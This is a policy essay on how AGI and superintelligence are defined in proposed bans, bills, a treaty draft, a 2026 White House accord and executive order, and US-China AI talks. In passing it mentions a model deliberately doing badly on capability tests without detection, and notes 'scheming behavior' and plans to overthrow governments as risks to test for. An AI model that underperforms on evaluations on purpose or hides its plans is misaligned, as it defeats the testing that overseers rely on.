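The US defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 gives AGI a more direct role. It requires the Department of Defense to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI and preparing policy for systems that approach or reach it. The term helps set the committee's agenda but doesn't determine which companies must comply with a safety rule. Vague wording does less harm there than it would in SB 53, because the committee can examine several kinds of advanced AI without first deciding which is AGI.

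## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

European and Californian law lets a company build almost any model, provided it assesses the risks and reports them. Some campaigners and politicians want governments to ban the most powerful systems, which they usually call superintelligence. Such a ban depends heavily on how superintelligence is defined, because developers have to know what is banned before they start work.

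### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Anthony Aguirre, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would not be lifted until there was both "strong public buy-in" and a broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be developed "safely and controllably". The statement's website lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition run by the campaign group Ekō.

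The demand itself doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This standard is much higher than the one in most definitions of AGI. A system that only matched the best specialist in every field wouldn't meet it. The description also doesn't mention autonomy, so the ban would cover a very advanced version of Scientist AI, the question-answering system that Bengio and colleagues propose as a safer alternative to agents.

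The two conditions are vague too. The Statement doesn't say how many scientists make a consensus or which country's public has to agree. It says only that the ban should not end before both conditions hold, so governments could keep it longer.

Whether scientists agree would also depend on what kind of superintelligence they pictured. Suppose 90% of researchers thought that a superintelligence that only answers questions would be safe, but only 20% thought that one that acts on its own would be. If half of them pictured the first kind and half the second, a survey about "superintelligence" would find that 55% thought it safe, which would not be an accurate measure of opinion about either kind.

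Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the organisers' own polling, 64% of people agreed with the Statement and 5% supported the status quo. This is some evidence that the public dislikes the race to build superintelligence, but little evidence of whether people would support a ban on any particular model.

### Which training run would break the ban

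The main practical objection is that nobody can tell in advance which training run would produce a superintelligence. A developer chooses the data and the amount of computation, and then finds out what the model can do. By the time tests showed that it outperformed all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, the developer would already have broken the ban. The tests might also mislead, since GPT-6 Astra could do badly on purpose without being detected when testers told it to.

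A ban on only those training runs that will probably produce a superintelligence would still allow a lot of risk. Suppose ten companies each start a run that has a 2% chance of producing one. Every run would be legal, but if the runs are independent, the chance that at least one produces a superintelligence is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18).

Supporters can reply that a political demand doesn't need to contain a legal test. The Future of Life Institute says the Statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many people oppose a rush to superintelligence. Campaigners against nuclear tests called for a ban in the 1950s, when governments still disagreed about how to detect underground explosions. The 1963 treaty banned tests everywhere except underground, so the campaign achieved a lot before anyone had solved the detection problem.

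This is a good defence of the Statement, but whoever writes the law still has to choose a test for which systems to prohibit. Some signatories may want to stop next year's models, while others may think no planned model comes close to superintelligence. They can all sign the same sentence and might not discover that they disagree until a legislator proposes a limit.

### Limits on computation and research

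Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would restrict the scale of AI training and forbid dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Verification is a key part of the plan because the parties wouldn't trust each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

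A limit on the scale of training removes the need to predict what a model will be able to do. Suppose a treaty forbade any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. By the usual approximation, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would forbid that training run even if the model only translated documents, but would allow a 10²³ FLOP run that produced a model that designed viruses.

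To enforce this limit, inspectors would have to find the computer chips and check what they were being used for. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the forbidden amount takes about 29,000 days on one chip, 29 days on 1,000 chips and less than 3 days on 10,000. The treaty's limit is therefore out of reach for a few hobbyists, but a large data centre could exceed it within days. Inspectors would need to check how chips are used as well as count them, because a company could use the same 10,000 chips for years to answer customers' questions without training anything. Governments would have to let inspectors see work that companies and armies prefer to keep secret.

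The treaty's limit on training would not be enough without its limit on research. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so they would eventually be able to build the systems the treaty was written to prevent while staying within the training limit.

Scher and colleagues want to stop research that advances towards superintelligence and research that makes the agreement harder to verify. A method for training one model across thousands of small, scattered computers would probably be in the second group, even if its inventor only wanted to help universities that can't afford a data centre.

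The definition of superintelligence still matters in this plan. An inspector can apply a FLOP limit without one, but also has to decide whether research leads towards superintelligence. A study of how models store memories, for example, could lead to better safety checks, a more capable model, or quite possibly both.

Another gap in any limit on training is that better supporting software can make existing models more capable without further training, as happened with Astra. If the treaty allowed people to keep using these models, the research rules would determine whether they could keep improving them this way.

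### Two bills in the US Congress

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill would require the Department of Energy to set up a programme within 90 days to test the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour. Companies that didn't comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill wouldn't ban superintelligence. The latest action Legisletter lists is the bill's referral to a committee on the day it was introduced.

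The bill defines both "advanced artificial intelligence system" and "artificial superintelligence". According to an unofficial summary from Congress Docket, the first is a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though the Secretary of Energy could, with Congress's approval, replace that definition. The summary's definition of superintelligence includes superhuman cognitive performance and long-term autonomous operation, but the Future of Life Institute's description does not include autonomy.

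The duty to take part in testing depends on the number, so officials could begin testing without deciding whether any system was superintelligent. The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" doesn't depend on that decision either. According to Congress Docket, the list includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want an actual ban. In their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, superintelligence means a system of either of two kinds:

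- one that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that somebody can easily modify to do so
- one that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government

The first part of this definition is much too broad for the term "superintelligence". Most writers would use "AGI" for a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks, and some would call it only "competent AGI". Tern, the imaginary office system, only matches typical workers, but it would probably count as superintelligence here. Several chatbots that people already use might also count, since the summary doesn't specify which humans or how many tasks. The bill would ban developing or deploying such a system. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, companies could face "the corporate death penalty", and a new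 federal agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

The second part is closer to what most people fear, but it is very hard to test because nobody can let a system try to overthrow a government. Evaluators would have to infer this ability from smaller tests of skills such as hacking, persuading people and hiding plans, and they might reasonably disagree about how much those tests prove.

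Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until the new agency had set clear rules. The pause would give officials time to write a better definition, but they would still need some definition of "advanced" to decide which developers must pause.

### The White House's new name for AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord doesn't restrict superintelligence. Its duties apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

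Such companies are supposed to have four layers of protection. The first is internal controls during training and deployment, which cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and whether the models behave as intended. The second is a team inside the company that checks that the controls work, and the third is an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently. The fourth is a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

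The Accord does not seem to define "super intelligence" or "frontier model", so a company could dispute whether its model was a frontier model. The words "training and deploying" might also leave out a developer that trains a dangerous model and keeps it for its own research. Few of the signatories could plausibly deny that they make frontier models, so the missing definition matters more for other developers.

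The definition also matters less than it would in a law, because a company that breaks its promise faces no consequences under the Accord itself. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the document sets no penalties, names no auditors and puts no agency in charge of supervision. The Accord also doesn't specify in detail what an auditor must test.

An executive order that Trump signed the same day does define "Super Intelligence". According to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the term covers exactly what existing law calls "artificial intelligence", and government agencies must now use it instead of "AI" wherever the law allows. Under the legal definition given in Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026), any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives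 that people set counts as super intelligence, including a spam filter.

The order doesn't mention the Accord, so this definition doesn't settle what the Accord means. It also doesn't change any statute or impose duties on companies, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). But it could cause confusion. If an official said the government wanted to promote "super intelligence", a listener might think of spam filters or machines that outperform all humans. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence would have to explain that they didn't mean spam filters.

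### What has followed the Accord

The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition. Only Congress could adopt it, and the order doesn't say whether the proposal will be public. There seems to be no report that the adviser has delivered it. In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, would make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably require a formal process and could lead to a free-speech lawsuit.

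There has been more activity on oversight. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, which means by about the start of February 2027.

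The Force held its first meeting in late October. Its tasks include working out how existing liability laws apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). One of its vice chairs, Andrew Ferguson, also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several of these companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Neither inquiry requires a definition of superintelligence. A court can decide whether a company misled its customers by comparing what the company promised with what its product did.

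### A dialogue with two names

The United States and China also use different names for their talks on AI. On 25 September, Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). According to the American account, both sides agreed to the American term, but Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it.

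The two governments' names for the subject of their talks probably refer to the same thing. Two days before the announcement, Croxton (2026) reported in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump was trying to rebrand AI with an existing technical term. If "super intelligence" had its older meaning, Washington would have announced talks about machines that don't exist yet, while Beijing's talks would include fraud, hacking and chatbots.

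Neither government seems to have published a definition, and no known duty depends on one. For the incident channel, agreeing on what counts as an incident is more important. If an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other, officials would need to know whether to report it, whatever they called the technology. They might also disagree about whether to report a failed attempt.

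### The costs of getting the line wrong

The documents would treat Tern very differently. The table assumes, as before, that Tern's developer trained each of its thirty models with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Document | What determines whether it applies | Does it cover Tern? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | No |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | Matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks | Probably |
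| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing programme | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Yes, if the thirty models count together |
| White House Accord | "Frontier models" | Unclear |
| Executive order | Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | Yes |

The executive order covers Tern, but this hardly matters because the order only sets the term officials use for it. Under Sanders and Casar's ban, a similarly broad definition could send Tern's developer to prison for automating office work.

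A ban can also fail in the other direction and miss a dangerous system. The usual argument for a broad ban is that this error is worse, because a company can train a harmless model a few years later, but nobody may be able to undo a catastrophe. Suppose p is the probability that a system is dangerous, B is the cost of blocking it if it is harmless, and M is the cost of allowing it if it is dangerous. Blocking it has the lower expected cost when:

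p × M > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + M)

If B is $50 billion and M is $100 trillion, blocking is better when the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 2,000. If the system would bring medical and scientific benefits worth $5 trillion, that threshold rises to about 1 in 21.

This supports setting the limit well below the point where superintelligence seems likely. But nobody can reliably distinguish a 1 in 2,000 chance from a 1 in 20,000 chance for a kind of machine that has never existed, so the formula can justify blocking almost anything if M is large enough. The formula also assumes that a blocked system stays blocked. If a broad ban drove developers to countries that hadn't joined, or angered so many people that a later government repealed it, some of the danger would return with less supervision.

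A ban that is too narrow may also make people less vigilant once it is in force. If politicians believed they had dealt with superintelligence, they might be slower to act on a system just below the limit that was very good at designing viruses.

### Vague words as a way to agree

Precise wording would have made several of these agreements harder to reach. If the Statement had included a FLOP limit, people who thought the limit too high or too low would not have signed. The six companies compete with each other and would have argued over which models counted as "frontier". American and Chinese officials could start talking without first agreeing on what to call their subject.

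Vague wording can also last longer. National Law Review warns that rules that prescribe every technical safeguard could soon be obsolete. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

Arnold & Porter points out that courts and insurers may come to treat voluntary commitments as the normal standard of care, even for companies that never signed them. Regulators could also accuse a signatory of deception if it broke its promises. A judge might then have to decide what "frontier model" means during a lawsuit, with much less time and technical help than the companies had when they wrote the phrase.

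How vague a definition can be depends on what happens to people who interpret it differently. Two governments that disagree about what their dialogue covers can discuss it at the next meeting, but a researcher who faces 20 years in prison needs to know beforehand which training runs are illegal. Legislators could state a broad aim, such as preventing superintelligence, in the opening lines of a ban and attach penalties only to limits that a developer can check before training starts. They would have to revise those limits often, and the limits would still sometimes cover harmless work or miss something dangerous.
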